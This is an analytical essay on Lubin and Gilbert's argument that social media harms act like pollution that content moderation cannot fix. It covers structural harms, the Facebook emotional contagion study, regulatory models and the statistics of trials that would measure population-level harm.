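# Nathaniel Lubin and Thomas Krendl Gilbert on treating social media harms as pollution

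## What the 2022 essay argues about content moderation

Nathaniel Lubin and Thomas Krendl Gilbert published the essay "Social media is polluting society. Moderation alone won't fix the problem" in MIT Technology Review on 9 August 2022. They argue that a social media company could enforce its rules about posts perfectly and still do damage, because part of the damage comes from its other choices, such as how its software selects and spreads the posts that remain. They compare the companies to polluters and suggest that an outside body might one day have to hold them to account.

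Lubin, a former head of digital strategy in the Obama White House, was a fellow in 2022 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York. Gilbert was a postdoctoral fellow there and was also affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2023 they published a much longer white paper detailing the proposal.

### How a feed chooses what to show

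A large platform holds far more material than anyone could look at, so it uses a recommender system, which is software that picks the items each user sees next using records of past behaviour. *Accountability Infrastructure*, a white paper by Lubin and Gilbert (2023), describes the process for a video service such as YouTube or TikTok. A user or an advertiser uploads a video. The system places a small subset of all the available videos in a viewer's queue, and an algorithm picks the next one to play. The system then records the viewer's response as a set of metrics and uses them to reorder the queue. Staff decide what the algorithm should maximise, not which video each viewer sees. According to the white paper, the dominant metrics are those tied, directly or indirectly, to time spent.

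The white paper takes an example from a 2021 report by the journalist Karen Hao. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly relied on two numbers to justify any significant change to the ranking of Facebook's News Feed: how many users logged in on at least six days out of seven, and the total number of likes and comments. A user feeling worse lowers these numbers only if it makes that user log in, like or comment less.

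Advertising explains much of the appeal of such numbers. Most big platforms charge users nothing and sell advertisers space in the feed, so more time in the feed means more space to sell. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a guide for courts from a public health programme at Harvard, describes the ranking systems of the major advertising-supported platforms as product designs built to maximise time spent and advertising revenue. Tuning a product to increase time spent, clicks, comments and return visits is called engagement optimisation. In the white paper, Lubin and Gilbert also claim that any sufficiently large platform would distort what people make, share and look at, even without advertising. They offer little argument for this, but the case against engagement optimisation doesn't depend on it.

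### What moderators do

The white paper's glossary defines content moderation as reviewing individual user posts, and possibly removing them, generally according to written rules. Companies use both automated tools and large workforces of contractors to do this. Facebook had about 15,000 of these contractors when the COVID-19 pandemic sent moderators home and severely disrupted moderation.

Lubin and Gilbert see value in moderation. They write in the white paper that without it, platforms fill with abuse, advertisers refuse to appear beside that abuse, and users come to dislike the product. Their example is Twitter, where fraud, abuse and incitement to violence rose after Elon Musk fired two-thirds of the moderators.

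Moderation as companies practise it also has many problems. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in industry and civil society. The participants largely agreed that good moderation would be, among other things, consistent, proactive and transparent. Blackwell attributes companies' failure to provide it partly to exploitative labour practices, chronic underinvestment in safety and the pressures of global scale. These are reasons to improve moderation, but Lubin and Gilbert's argument starts by supposing that it has already been improved.

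### The argument from perfect moderation

The clearest short statement of the essay's position is CHAI's *Social Media is Polluting Society. Content Moderation Alone Won’t Fix the Problem* (2022), a notice that the Berkeley centre posted about the essay. On its summary, perfectly implemented moderation would still miss many issues that people portray as moderation problems and that really are something else. With the white paper's help, the reasoning can be set out like this:

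- Moderators judge single items against rules.
- Some harms come from the sum of the items that the rules permit, and from the way software selects them.
- Therefore perfect moderation would leave those harms in place.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Suppose a fourteen-year-old spends her evenings looking at photographs of other people's bodies, holidays and parties. None of the photographs breaks a rule, and no sensible rule would forbid them. A moderator who reviewed the three hundred from one evening would approve them all. If a year of such evenings leaves her more depressed than she would have been without them, the cause is the number of photographs and how they were selected, and the moderator's job doesn't include judging either.

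In the white paper, Lubin and Gilbert call the two kinds of injury acute and structural harms. An acute harm is damage that one individual or system inflicts on another individual through a discrete action over a short time. Their examples are harassment and threats, self-harm, copyright infringement and pornography. A structural harm builds up through exposure to a series of damaging objects or systems and adversely affects a defined population. Their examples are discrimination, reduced belief in institutions and harm to mental health. They suggest that structural harm might arise, for example, through damaging comparisons with other people, a "burrowing" into material that can end in conspiracy thinking, and new ways of feeling that one belongs or is excluded. Some of these harms could reinforce themselves. If a decline in mental health makes people use a platform more, as in addiction,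 the decline will look like success in the engagement metrics, and the system will serve more of whatever caused it.

Harms don't divide cleanly into acute and structural. The white paper counts disinformation as structural, yet companies write rules against false posts and moderators take them down. It lists self-harm as acute and mental health as structural, though a feed that shows a vulnerable teenager one post about self-harm after another plainly belongs on both lists. It seems better to read the distinction as one between causes, since the same depression might come from one vicious message or from a thousand innocuous pictures. The argument then covers only the share of harm that comes from accumulation and selection, and it doesn't establish how big that share is. Lubin and Gilbert are unsure, and write that platform harms are "partially (perhaps primarily) structural". If the structural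 share is tiny, the argument is still valid, but regulators have little reason to care about it.

### The emotional contagion experiment

In *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*, a 2022 conference poster, Lubin and Gilbert cite Facebook's emotional contagion study as an actual case. Facebook researcher Adam Kramer published the study in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. It caused an uproar, mostly because the users had not knowingly agreed to take part.

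For one week in January 2012, the researchers altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. They classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. For one group of users, each positive post by a friend had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group, which lost a comparable proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote afterwards.

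When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When users saw fewer negative posts, their share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and their share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was a difference of a fiftieth of a standard deviation between the group averages (Cohen's *d* = 0.02).

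If the experiment shows a harm, it is one that no rule about posts could catch. The researchers changed only the mix of posts. Every post they withheld or let through was acceptable, so a reviewer who examined the posts one by one would have found nothing to object to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection alone can alter how people behave, which the argument needs.

The "harm" part is much weaker. Counting words is a crude way to measure mood, a week is short, and one word in a thousand is not an injury in any ordinary sense. Kramer and his co-authors argued that such small effects matter because of Facebook's size, and estimated that even a far smaller one would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That estimate doesn't show how many people end up worse off, which is what matters here. If mood follows a bell curve, the lowest 5 per cent of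 people are in serious trouble, and a change to the feed permanently moves everybody down by 0.02 standard deviations, then the share in trouble rises to about 5.2 per cent, or roughly 200,000 extra people for every 100 million users. That would be a serious structural harm, and nobody would notice it in any individual. But the experiment supports none of these assumptions. It didn't measure distress, and it didn't follow users long enough to learn whether the effect lasts.

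The true effect might also be larger than the measured one. An earlier version of *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) stated in its title that small effects in experiments can coexist with large ones in the world. The paper's main point is that published trials typically change one person's use while her friends carry on as before. Critics of social media worry about what happens when everyone's use changes at once. The paper was discussing trials in which people quit, but the point seems to apply here too. Facebook altered the feeds of a small fraction of its users, most of whose friends had ordinary feeds, so moods had little chance to spread back and forth among friends. This is a reason not to treat 0.02 as a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the true effect is large.

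Users who saw more of their friends' good news also wrote more cheerfully. Kramer and his co-authors noted that this runs against the theory that other people's happy posts make us miserable by comparison. The finding is awkward for the white paper, in which damaging comparison is one of the main routes to structural harm. Given this, Lubin and Gilbert read too much into the study when they write in the white paper that it raised the prospect of Facebook psychologically manipulating hundreds of millions of people in close to real time. The study showed that Facebook could very slightly change the words hundreds of thousands of people used.

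A more recent experiment made moderation stricter while leaving access to the platforms unchanged. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen users a browser extension that hid posts and comments above a set threshold of toxicity, and followed 664 desktop users over six weeks. They conclude that curbing toxic content can have unintended negative psychological effects, even where it brings other social benefits. This fits Lubin and Gilbert's view that removing bad items is the wrong tool for protecting mental health. But it fits equally well with the view that feeds do little harm to mental health, so it can't settle whether structural harm exists. The extension also filtered content only for its own users, whereas perfect moderation would change what everyone sees and probably what everyone posts.

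### Whether the argument depends on a narrow definition

The most obvious philosophical worry is that perfect moderation would leave the structural harms untouched only if "moderation" is defined narrowly. In "Content Moderation as Systems Thinking" (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that it is misleading to picture moderation as a sort of court that rules on one post after another. She argued that much of what matters happens earlier, in choices about design, staffing, automated tools and which errors to tolerate, and that regulators should look there. If moderation already includes the design of the system, then perfect moderation would include perfect design, and it would not leave the structural harms untouched.

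Kate Klonick, whose earlier work described the people, rules and processes behind platforms' decisions about speech, answered Douek in "Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men" (2023). As her title suggests, she objected that Douek had attacked something of a caricature, and that scholars had been studying moderation as a system for years. Neither was writing about Lubin and Gilbert, but following Klonick, one could also ask of their essay who believes that moderation is only the review of single posts.

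Quite a few people inside the companies also use "content moderation" in this narrow sense. Sahar Massachi, who had worked on "integrity" at Facebook, wrote in MIT Technology Review in December 2021 that companies should put integrity design ahead of content moderation. By integrity design he meant work on incentives and systems, which seldom involves decisions about specific posts or people. Ravi Iyer, in *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, recalls learning in his four years at Meta that moderation was a "band-aid" and that progress at scale required rethinking the core algorithms. The white paper makes a similar distinction between teams. Product teams pursue growth, while legal and policy teams, including most of the staff who handle safety, act as a counterweight after the fact. Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge in the white paper that moderation often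 happens at scale and by automated means, but they argue that even then the limits apply to specific posts and not to the systems that promote them. They cite both Douek and Klonick there in a footnote and put the wider debate outside their scope.

Only the slogan, then, depends on the narrow definition. Anyone who prefers Douek's usage can replace "perfect moderation" with "perfect enforcement of rules about posts", and the reasoning still holds. Some disagreement remains, however. A company could follow Douek's advice, with well-designed procedures, sensible error rates and full reports to a regulator, and never find out whether its users were becoming more depressed. Lubin and Gilbert want the test to be the state of the population. In the white paper they call this a move from harms located in outputs to harms located in outcomes. I expect a defender of systemic moderation would reply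 that she can add outcomes to her list.

 Nothing in her position rules that out.

### How readers received the essay

The essay drew little direct response. The magazine featured it in its newsletter, and on 10 October 2022 CHAI posted a one-paragraph notice that summarises the argument without evaluating it. Lubin and Gilbert cite the essay in the poster and in the white paper, where they say its point was that regulators, politicians and the platforms had given moderation attention out of proportion to the real problem. No published critique of the essay itself has turned up, nor any citation of it by other writers.

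Lubin and Gilbert later summarized the essay in more cautious terms than its title. On the poster, they recall arguing in the magazine that a new federal agency or "social media czar" may someday be needed, but not until data tie structural harms to specific design decisions.

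## What the comparison with pollution means and where it breaks down

An externality is a cost that someone's decision imposes on other people and that the price does not reflect. Smoke is the textbook example. Suppose a factory owner makes a profit of £100 on the first tonne of steel each day, £90 on the second, £80 on the third, and so on. The smoke from each tonne costs the neighbours £45 in laundry and medicine. The owner will make ten tonnes, because even the tenth earns £10. But from the seventh tonne onwards, the neighbours lose more than the owner gains. The last four tonnes earn £100 in total and do £180 of damage. An owner who had to pay for the damage would make only six tonnes.

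That owner would still produce some smoke, because the first six tonnes earn £450 and do only £270 of damage. Pollution control therefore usually means choosing a tolerable amount of smoke and holding factories to it.

A social media company choosing how to rank its feed is in a polluter's position. It collects the advertising revenue from extra engagement, but if the same ranking leaves a town more suspicious or a school in need of another counsellor, other people bear the consequences. The Regulatory Review's *Detoxifying Social Media* reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Jack Balkin: companies that don't have to bear these consequences will put profit first and underinvest in content moderation. Balkin's version shows that the externality argument doesn't favour design over moderation, because a company that doesn't bear the consequences will underinvest in both.

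Spelled out, the comparison goes roughly like this:

| Part of pollution control | Factory | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | Smoke from the chimney | A change to the ranking or design |
| Ambient level | Soot in the town's air | The rate of distress or distrust in a population |
| Monitoring | Instruments in the chimney and around the town | Surveys and experiments on users |
| Legal limit | A maximum for the smoke or the soot | A maximum for the worsening a product may cause |

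Structural harms would show up in the second row.

### Two models for a regulator

CHAI's notice about the 2022 essay names two models for the outside body, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The EPA lets a factory run as long as its continuing emissions stay within set limits, whereas the FDA makes a drug company prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

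The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a product is harmful, which is roughly the situation with feeds. The EPA's approach would let a feed run until someone showed that it does damage, while the FDA's would keep it off the market until the company showed that it doesn't. Approval before release would also be hard to apply to software that changes constantly. Lubin and Gilbert write in the white paper that teams continuously push small updates into live products, and that no reasonable enforcement regime could disrupt this.

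The white paper's method comes from drug trials, with comparison groups, independent analysts and oversight by an accredited body. But its burden of proof is closer to the EPA's, because companies may maximise whatever they like until they meaningfully affect the health of a population.

CHAI's account of the essay mentions no numerical cap. The new body would identify and evaluate harms, and could gain enforcement powers if the harms persisted. The white paper does call for standards on how large an effect must be to trigger intervention, but it doesn't propose a figure.

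On their 2022 poster, Lubin and Gilbert write that an agency should wait for data linking harms to design decisions. This condition rules out the FDA model for now, because that model is meant to act before anyone has demonstrated harm. The condition could also become circular, since the companies hold the data and have little reason to produce evidence that would get them regulated. The poster states that platforms "must implement" methods for randomised trials, without specifying who would make them. One way out, suggested in the white paper, is a law that only requires companies to report. Lubin and Gilbert assume that clear public evidence of harm would then push companies to change.

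### Earlier comparisons

Lubin and Gilbert weren't the first to describe the companies' products as polluting. In January 2019 the internet pioneer Judy Estrin wrote about "digital pollution" in Washington Monthly. Her essay begins with Victorian London, where human and industrial waste poured into the Thames and cholera killed tens of thousands of people between the 1830s and the 1860s. By the 1870s the authorities were calling such waste "pollution", and Estrin thinks that naming the problem was crucial to managing it. She wants similar research on the internet to identify the digital pollutants and the levels at which they become dangerous, so that society can decide how much of them to tolerate in exchange for the benefits. She also asks whether hiring more moderators is the digital equivalent of "clean coal", which anticipates the title of the 2022 essay by three and a half years.

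Estrin doesn't explain how to measure her pollutants, and several of them, such as hate speech and misinformation, are things that people post. A reader could therefore agree with most of her essay and conclude that companies need better moderators. Lubin and Gilbert attribute the pollution to companies' own decisions and propose experiments to test for it.

Massachi (2021), in *How to save our social media by treating it like a city*, also describes social media as a city with raw sewage running in the streets, but blames bad planning. Physical cities limit bad behaviour partly because a person can only be in one place at a time. Online, Massachi writes, a person can post in 400 groups an hour for free and set up a new identity in two minutes. Massachi proposes restoring some friction. New accounts would have to pass a sort of driving exam before using the most easily abused features, and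 a "speed bump" would temporarily lock anyone who posted or commented at an implausible rate out of that feature.

Massachi is mainly concerned with harms that users inflict on each other, and blames the company for designing a platform that makes this easy. In the pollution comparison, the company itself is the source of the harm, so the work required is different. A company could immediately add speed bumps that slow down rapid posting, without surveying anyone's mental health, and they would probably stop a good deal of spam. But they would not help a fourteen-year-old who is looking at three hundred ordinary photographs and whose friends all post at an ordinary speed.

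### Where feeds are unlike smoke

People choose to open an app and get something out of it, but nobody chooses to breathe a factory's smoke. If a user scrolls until she is miserable, much of the harm falls on her, so it isn't an externality. Tobacco may be a better comparison. In *Platform Temperance*, Read quotes the lawyer Joel Wertheimer, who points out that cigarettes caused "internalities" as well as externalities. An internality is a harm that people do to themselves, as smokers do when they want to quit but can't. The tobacco comparison fits the concerns about addiction in the white paper much better than the pollution comparison does.

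The pollution comparison fits social trust best, because someone who has never used social media still lives among neighbours who trust each other less. It fits mental health only partly. A girl might wish that nobody in her class used an app and still join because everyone else does. Her classmates' choices then harm her, even though she signed up voluntarily.

The benefits also complicate the remedy. A factory can fit a filter and still make equally good steel, but Estrin concedes that online "value and harm are often one and the same". Lubin and Gilbert give a small example from late 2020 and early 2021, when the non-profit Fellow Americans tested videos urging Americans to follow public health advice about COVID-19. The most persuasive videos showed health workers, especially nurses, describing emergency rooms and how rule-breakers had made things worse. They also tended to reduce viewers'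 trust in other people. The group later found messages that persuaded people without lowering trust in the same way, so something like a filter existed. But the researchers had to look for it, and they measured only immediate reactions in a controlled setting.

The same feed may also help one person and hurt another. Recommendations that find friends for a lonely teenager might make her classmate feel left out. Soot harms some people's lungs more than others', but it doesn't improve anyone's. Lubin and Gilbert would measure the relevant groups separately, because an overall average can hide serious damage to a few people. This would identify who is harmed, but a regulator would still have to weigh that harm against the benefit to others. Lubin and Gilbert are hopeful that software can recommend content without helping one group at another's expense. Where it can't, the regulator faces a political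 choice that seldom comes up in regulating smoke.

Social media harm is also harder to measure than pollution. An inspector can measure soot in the same units in the chimney and in the street, but a platform's "emission" is a piece of code and the "ambient level" is, say, an average score on a depression questionnaire. The two share no units, and chemistry can't link them. Hours of use are the nearest thing to a dose, but an hour spent talking to a cousin is a different dose from an hour spent envying strangers. The harm may also not come from any single component. Lubin and Gilbert think TikTok's algorithm is no more sophisticated than Facebook's or Twitter's, and attribute the app's pull to how the algorithm, the interface and social conditions work together.

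All of this makes a harm hard to trace, as when a teenager uses four apps in an evening, sleeps badly and fails an exam the same week. According to the notes for *Measuring social media impacts on mental health*, a TechSequences podcast episode with Lubin, very little is known about the exact effects of companies' design decisions. Platforms have a large advantage over factories in tracing effects because they can test a new ranking on a random half of their users, while a factory can't keep its smoke away from a random half of the town. Even so, Lubin and Gilbert call tracing consequences back to design choices the major outstanding question for holding companies accountable. They want companies to log who made each change, why, and what effects would lead them to reverse it.

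### From smoke to drinking water

By June 2023 Lubin and Gilbert had mostly replaced the pollution comparison with one from public health, although the white paper still opens with a passage from *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. They also did this in an essay for The Atlantic, "We Need a Germ Theory for the Internet". The Berkman Klein Center's *We've been thinking about internet all wrong* (2023), a notice from the Harvard institute with which Lubin was affiliated, quotes the essay's central comparison, in which posts are like water, websites and other interfaces are like pumps, and unintended feedback loops are like the risk of infection.

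Contaminated water is a better comparison for social media than smoke, because people want water and seek it out, and a cholera outbreak would not be a good reason to ban it. The comparison also draws attention to the pumps that distribute the water, which suits an argument about how posts spread.

History News Network's *Want to Understand the Internet?*, a long excerpt from the Atlantic essay, describes how the London doctor John Snow traced the 1854 cholera epidemic in Soho to a pump on Broad Street. People who lived across the city fell ill if they happened to drink from it, but nobody recorded a case at a brewery close by, which got its water elsewhere. This was a natural experiment because circumstances had sorted people into those who drank the water and those who didn't. Snow could identify the pump as the source without knowing what in the water was making people ill.

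Lubin and Gilbert conclude from John Snow's work on cholera that a regulator can act on a well-established cause before anyone understands the mechanism. This fits poorly with the Atlantic headline, since Snow managed without a germ theory. Cholera was also an easier case, because deaths are simple to count, the disease kills quickly, and most people in Soho weren't drinking from several pumps at once. Lubin and Gilbert partly concede this when they write that the clear goals of nineteenth-century public health made interventions comparatively easy to evaluate. Snow's success shows that an intervention can work without a known mechanism, but not whether the effects of a social media feed are large or distinct enough to find.

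The history of miasma theory is a warning that the most disgusting material online may not do the most damage. Snow's opponents believed that foul air from rotting matter spread disease, so they thought a street that stank was dangerous. But no major outbreak followed the Great Stink of 1858, when the smell of the Thames reached Parliament, and slaughterhouses that smelled better than others could still spread disease. The browser extension experiment, in which hiding toxic posts had some negative psychological effects, hints that offensiveness can be a poor guide to harm online too.

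The history complicates this moral, however. The Great Stink led London to put Joseph Bazalgette in charge of new sewers, and Estrin notes that the city never had another major cholera outbreak after they were complete. Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge that reformers often used miasma theory to justify successful sanitary measures, though they think it more often served as an excuse for leaving dirty districts alone. A defender of moderation could fairly reply that cleaning up what smells has sometimes reduced disease, even when the people doing it misunderstood how it helped.

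### Whether people catch ideas like diseases

Critics had attacked medical comparisons of this kind before the white paper appeared. Anderson (2020), in *Fake News is Not a Virus*, objects to research that treats social media users as bodies responding to a stimulus on an epidemic scale. Platforms record what people click and share, and researchers who rely on those records can easily overlook what the material meant to the people who shared it. Anderson also thinks that such research relies on a false account of earlier media scholarship, in which broadcasts supposedly injected ideas into a helpless public. The standard example is the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. Newspapers exaggerated the panic, and interviews at the time found that many listeners had checked the story, for instance by talking to friends or family. Anderson wants more research in which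 people give their own interpretations and scholars take them seriously.

Simon and Camargo (2023) likewise argue in *Autopsy of a metaphor* that information doesn't spread like a virus. In *The complexity of misinformation extends beyond virus and warfare analogies*, Frischlich and colleagues argue that the pollution analogy, like the virus and warfare analogies, captures only part of the problem.

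This criticism applies less to Lubin and Gilbert than to most. In their version of the comparison, a post is like water rather than a germ, and the danger lies in the feedback between users and software. They cite Anderson in the white paper, agree that scepticism about measuring the direct effects of posts is justified, and accept that behavioural data alone can't show whether a platform has prevented harm. They count ethnographers, along with data scientists, as the modern counterparts of epidemiologists. But they think regulation is the better way to deal with questions of meaning and power, because nobody can understand the social dynamics at all without new data and experiments. They also complain that critics of this kind tend to avoid saying how platforms ought to work.

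This answers the charge that they ignore interpretation, but their own measures still have a problem. Suppose a change to a feed spreads accurate reports of corruption in a city government, and residents' trust in their institutions falls. A survey would record the same decline if the reports were invented. More soot in the air is harmful whatever its source, but a regulator can't tell whether a loss of trust is harmful without asking what people read and whether they were right to believe it.

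## How harm to a population would be measured and limited

A platform that tests a new ranking already compares users who have it with users who don't, looking at time spent, comments and return visits. Lubin and Gilbert want the same comparison to cover the users' health. Their 2023 white paper lists nine administrative steps, and the core of them is this:

1. Choose a harm to prevent.
2. Choose a measure of it, and decide how large a worsening calls for action.
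3. Add the measure to the experiments that the company already runs.
4. Compare users who have a change with a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive it.
5. If the measure is worse among users who have the change, reverse the change or mitigate its effects, and escalate if that fails.

The remaining steps are to decide which companies the rules cover, who analyses the data, who sees the results and how to revise the rules.

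### From a harm to a measure

Lubin and Gilbert propose beginning with two harms that people across the political spectrum already want to prevent: poor mental health, especially among teenagers, and loss of trust between people. One reason is that they expect politicians to prefer inaction, which would be easier if the harms were disputed. They also suspect that harms share causes, so a remedy for the conspiracy thinking that lowers trust might also reduce the comparisons with others that lower mood. The shared causes are a guess, but the first reason is enough to justify starting with teenagers.

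A measure then has to pass three tests. It must be *actionable*, meaning that a product team can use it while deciding what to release. It must be *critical*, meaning that it tracks a specific outcome in a defined population, and that the outcome matters enough to justify limiting a company's choices. And it must be *comparable*, meaning that it is simple and standard enough to compare features or products. The number of likes is actionable and comparable, but it isn't critical because people's health doesn't depend on it. The suicide rate is critical, but suicides are too rare for a team to learn much from them in a three-month trial.

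Short questionnaires are a compromise between brevity and accuracy. The PHQ-2, a depression screen, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt down, depressed or hopeless, and how often they have had little interest or pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more usually counts as positive. Many people who screen positive turn out not to have depression. This matters less in a trial than in a clinic, because false positives that are equally common in both groups shrink the measured difference but can't create one.

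The white paper suggests measuring trust with a question pollsters have asked for decades, whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful when dealing with people. Lubin and Gilbert start with surveys because large platforms already run them. They also suggest the Photographic Affect Meter, in which a person picks one of 25 images to show her mood, and data on sleep and heart rate from volunteers' phones and fitness devices.

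### Adding the measure to a trial

The white paper describes three kinds of trial.

The simplest approach is to track a single launch, such as a new recommender system. Companies usually release a big new feature to a small share of users in a few places, then expand the release if engagement goes up. Under the proposal, they would consider the health measure alongside engagement at each stage.

Most changes are much smaller than this, and a team may release dozens in a quarter. Many teams already keep a holdout group to measure the combined effect of their changes, so the second kind of trial compares that group's health with other users' after a block of changes. The third does the same for the entire product, with a holdout group drawn from the full user base. Any company could run it, but a bad result wouldn't show which change caused the harm, so the remedy is to return the whole product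 to the last tested version.

In the second and third kinds, individual changes don't have to pass. A team could keep a feature that makes teenagers slightly sadder if another feature makes up for it. Lubin and Gilbert see this as an advantage because it leaves the trade-offs to designers. They would also exempt changes that couldn't plausibly harm a population, such as a new button colour.

The duties grow with the number of monthly users:

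| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring potential structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on those harms consistently |
| 50 million | Pass quarterly, enforceable assessments of the product's overall effects, with results for key subgroups |
| 100 million | Pass monthly assessments, plus tests of specific launches in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

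These duties could also apply to products other than social media, such as Netflix's recommendations or generative AI in a search engine. Evaluators with no financial stake, probably from universities or non-profits, would analyse the results, and the raw data would stay on the company's systems. Lubin and Gilbert expect most products to pass easily.

Some harmful products might pass the trials, because all three compare a product with an earlier version of itself. A feed that was already making people miserable when the rules began could continue to do so. Finding that harm would take a comparison with a different design, or with no feed at all. Lubin and Gilbert suggest that platforms test how other interfaces affect structural harms, but none of the three trials requires it. The monthly schedule is also poorly suited to structural harm, which by definition builds up over time, while the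 PHQ-2 covers only two weeks. The largest platforms would be tested most often, so each of their tests would have the least time to detect harm.

### How many people a trial needs

The following example is an illustration with invented rates. Suppose that 20 per cent of users with the old feed screen positive for depression, and that the new feed raises this to 21 per cent. An evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, using the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is

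n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The middle term reflects how much individual answers vary. The last term is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of half a point instead of a whole point takes about four times as many people.

A platform with 50 million users can easily find 25,600 people for each group. It has good reason to, because if all 50 million have the new feed, an increase of one percentage point means 500,000 more positive screens.

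Harm to a subgroup is harder to measure. If the rise occurs only in a group that makes up 2 per cent of users, a random sample must contain about 1.3 million people on each side to include 25,600 members of that group. A platform can instead oversample, which means deliberately inviting more of the group. This works well for fourteen-year-olds, because platforms know users' ages at least roughly. Lubin and Gilbert also want oversamples of queer users and religious minorities, but a platform would first have to work out who they are. Statistical models can improve estimates for small groups by using data from similar ones, though Lubin and Gilbert accept that many relevant groups will remain unmeasurable.

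These figures are for completed questionnaires. If one user in twenty responds, the platform has to send the questionnaire to about 512,000 people in each group. If the new feed makes its unhappiest users stop answering surveys, the results will understate the harm.

Repeating the test creates two further problems. The first is that small harms can accumulate undetected. Suppose each quarter's changes add 0.4 points to the rate of positive screens. With 25,600 people per group, each quarterly test has about a one-in-five chance of detecting the increase, and the evaluator has about a 40 per cent chance of missing all four. After a year the rate has risen by 1.6 points, which a comparison with the year-old version would almost certainly detect, so some holdout groups need to last much longer than a quarter. The second problem is false alarms. An evaluator who checks two measures in ten subgroups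 makes twenty comparisons each quarter. Even if the product is harmless, an average of one comparison per quarter will be "significant", and half of these results will be in the harmful direction. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these false alarms but require still larger samples.

### Trials of Covid-19 messages and Super Bowl advertisements

One of the two authors had already tested whether online content can change such measures. In randomised trials for the non-profit Fellow Americans and its education fund, some people saw a piece of digital content, others saw unrelated, neutral content, and everyone then answered questions. These trials included the Covid-19 videos of nurses, which tended to lower viewers' trust in other people. Later messages that avoided this loss tended to tell success stories.

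In February 2021 the group and Swayable, a company that assesses content, tested 25 Super Bowl advertisements. People's views of a brand's social effects correlated strongly with their intention to buy (0.87). Some advertisements raised trust and others lowered it. Those with a positive tone, an optimistic account of struggle or ordinary Americans telling their own stories tended to do better. On some measures of trust in institutions, the effects ranged from zero to slightly negative. Lubin and Gilbert hadn't expected that result and say it needs replication.

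Lubin and Gilbert don't offer these results as estimates of how platforms affect people. Viewers in a controlled setting saw selected items rather than a feed, and the researchers expected the effects to fade. Lubin and Gilbert say that finding real-world effects would require the infrastructure they propose.

The trials show that one short video advertisement can change people's answers to a survey question about trust. That sensitivity is helpful for a product team with three months to run a test, but it also means the answers may partly reflect whatever people have just watched. The trials also varied the content of the videos, each of which a moderator could have reviewed individually, while the white paper's argument is about selection and design. To support the central claim, an experiment would have to keep the available videos the same and change how the software chooses among them.

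### When users affect one another

A holdout group is useful only if its members are unaffected by the change, and on a social network they often aren't. Suppose a platform gives 99 per cent of a town a new ranking that rewards angry posts, and residents begin to write more of them. The holdout group keeps the old ranking, but its feeds are still drawn from what people now post. If the angrier posts lower everyone's trust by three points, and the new ranking lowers its own users' trust by another half point, the trial will show a loss of half a point when the true loss is three and a half.

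This kind of interference can make a harmful feature look good. If the feature shifts attention from the holdout group to its users, people in that group may feel worse, which would make the feature's users seem happier by comparison.

This is a serious difficulty for Lubin and Gilbert, because they think structural harm arises largely from feedback between people and software. The more a harm spreads from person to person, the less of it researchers will detect by comparing individuals. Trust is probably the worst case, because someone who loses trust in her neighbours may treat them differently, whichever version of the app they use.

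The usual remedy is to randomise whole communities. A platform could randomly choose half of several hundred schools, give everyone in them the new ranking, and compare the schools' averages with those of the other half. The result would then include the effects students have on each other. Companies already launch some products place by place, but here they would have to choose the places at random and include everyone there.

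Community trials need many more people, because students at the same school resemble each other, so each one adds less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each community and ρ measures how alike they are. With 500 students per school and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 6. The 25,600 people in the illustration become about 153,000, or 307 schools, in each group. Some of the effect would still spread to other schools through friendships. Randomising cities would reduce this, but there are fewer of them. No trial within one country can fully capture a change that reaches everybody in it, such as newspapers rewriting their headlines to suit the feed.

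### Who may choose the measures

Lubin and Gilbert would require companies to build the measures into their products but would not let them choose the measures. They say the criteria must come from legitimate sources that reflect "the will of affected publics". They prefer to have a body of experts evaluate the results, and suggest drawing on fields including child development, philosophy and law enforcement. A legislature could start the process, for example by deciding to limit children's exposure to whatever damages their mental health.

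It makes sense for the public to pick the harm and experts to pick the questionnaire, but the two choices are hard to separate. Whether a point on a depression scale should count equally for teenagers and adults is partly a moral question, and so is how large an effect should trigger a rollback. Lubin and Gilbert call both mental health and trust apolitical, which is plausible for depression but less so for trust, since accurate news of corruption can lower it. They expect disagreement about measures and don't regard it as a flaw, and their last step allows harms to be added and removed over time. They don't say whose view prevails if the experts and the public disagree.

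Companies can still influence the answers even if they don't make the choice. A platform could ask users about their mood just after showing them a run of cheerful videos, or hide distressing news during the survey period. Independent evaluators would need access to the results and control over when and how the platform asks its questions.

### Lubin's later versions of the proposal

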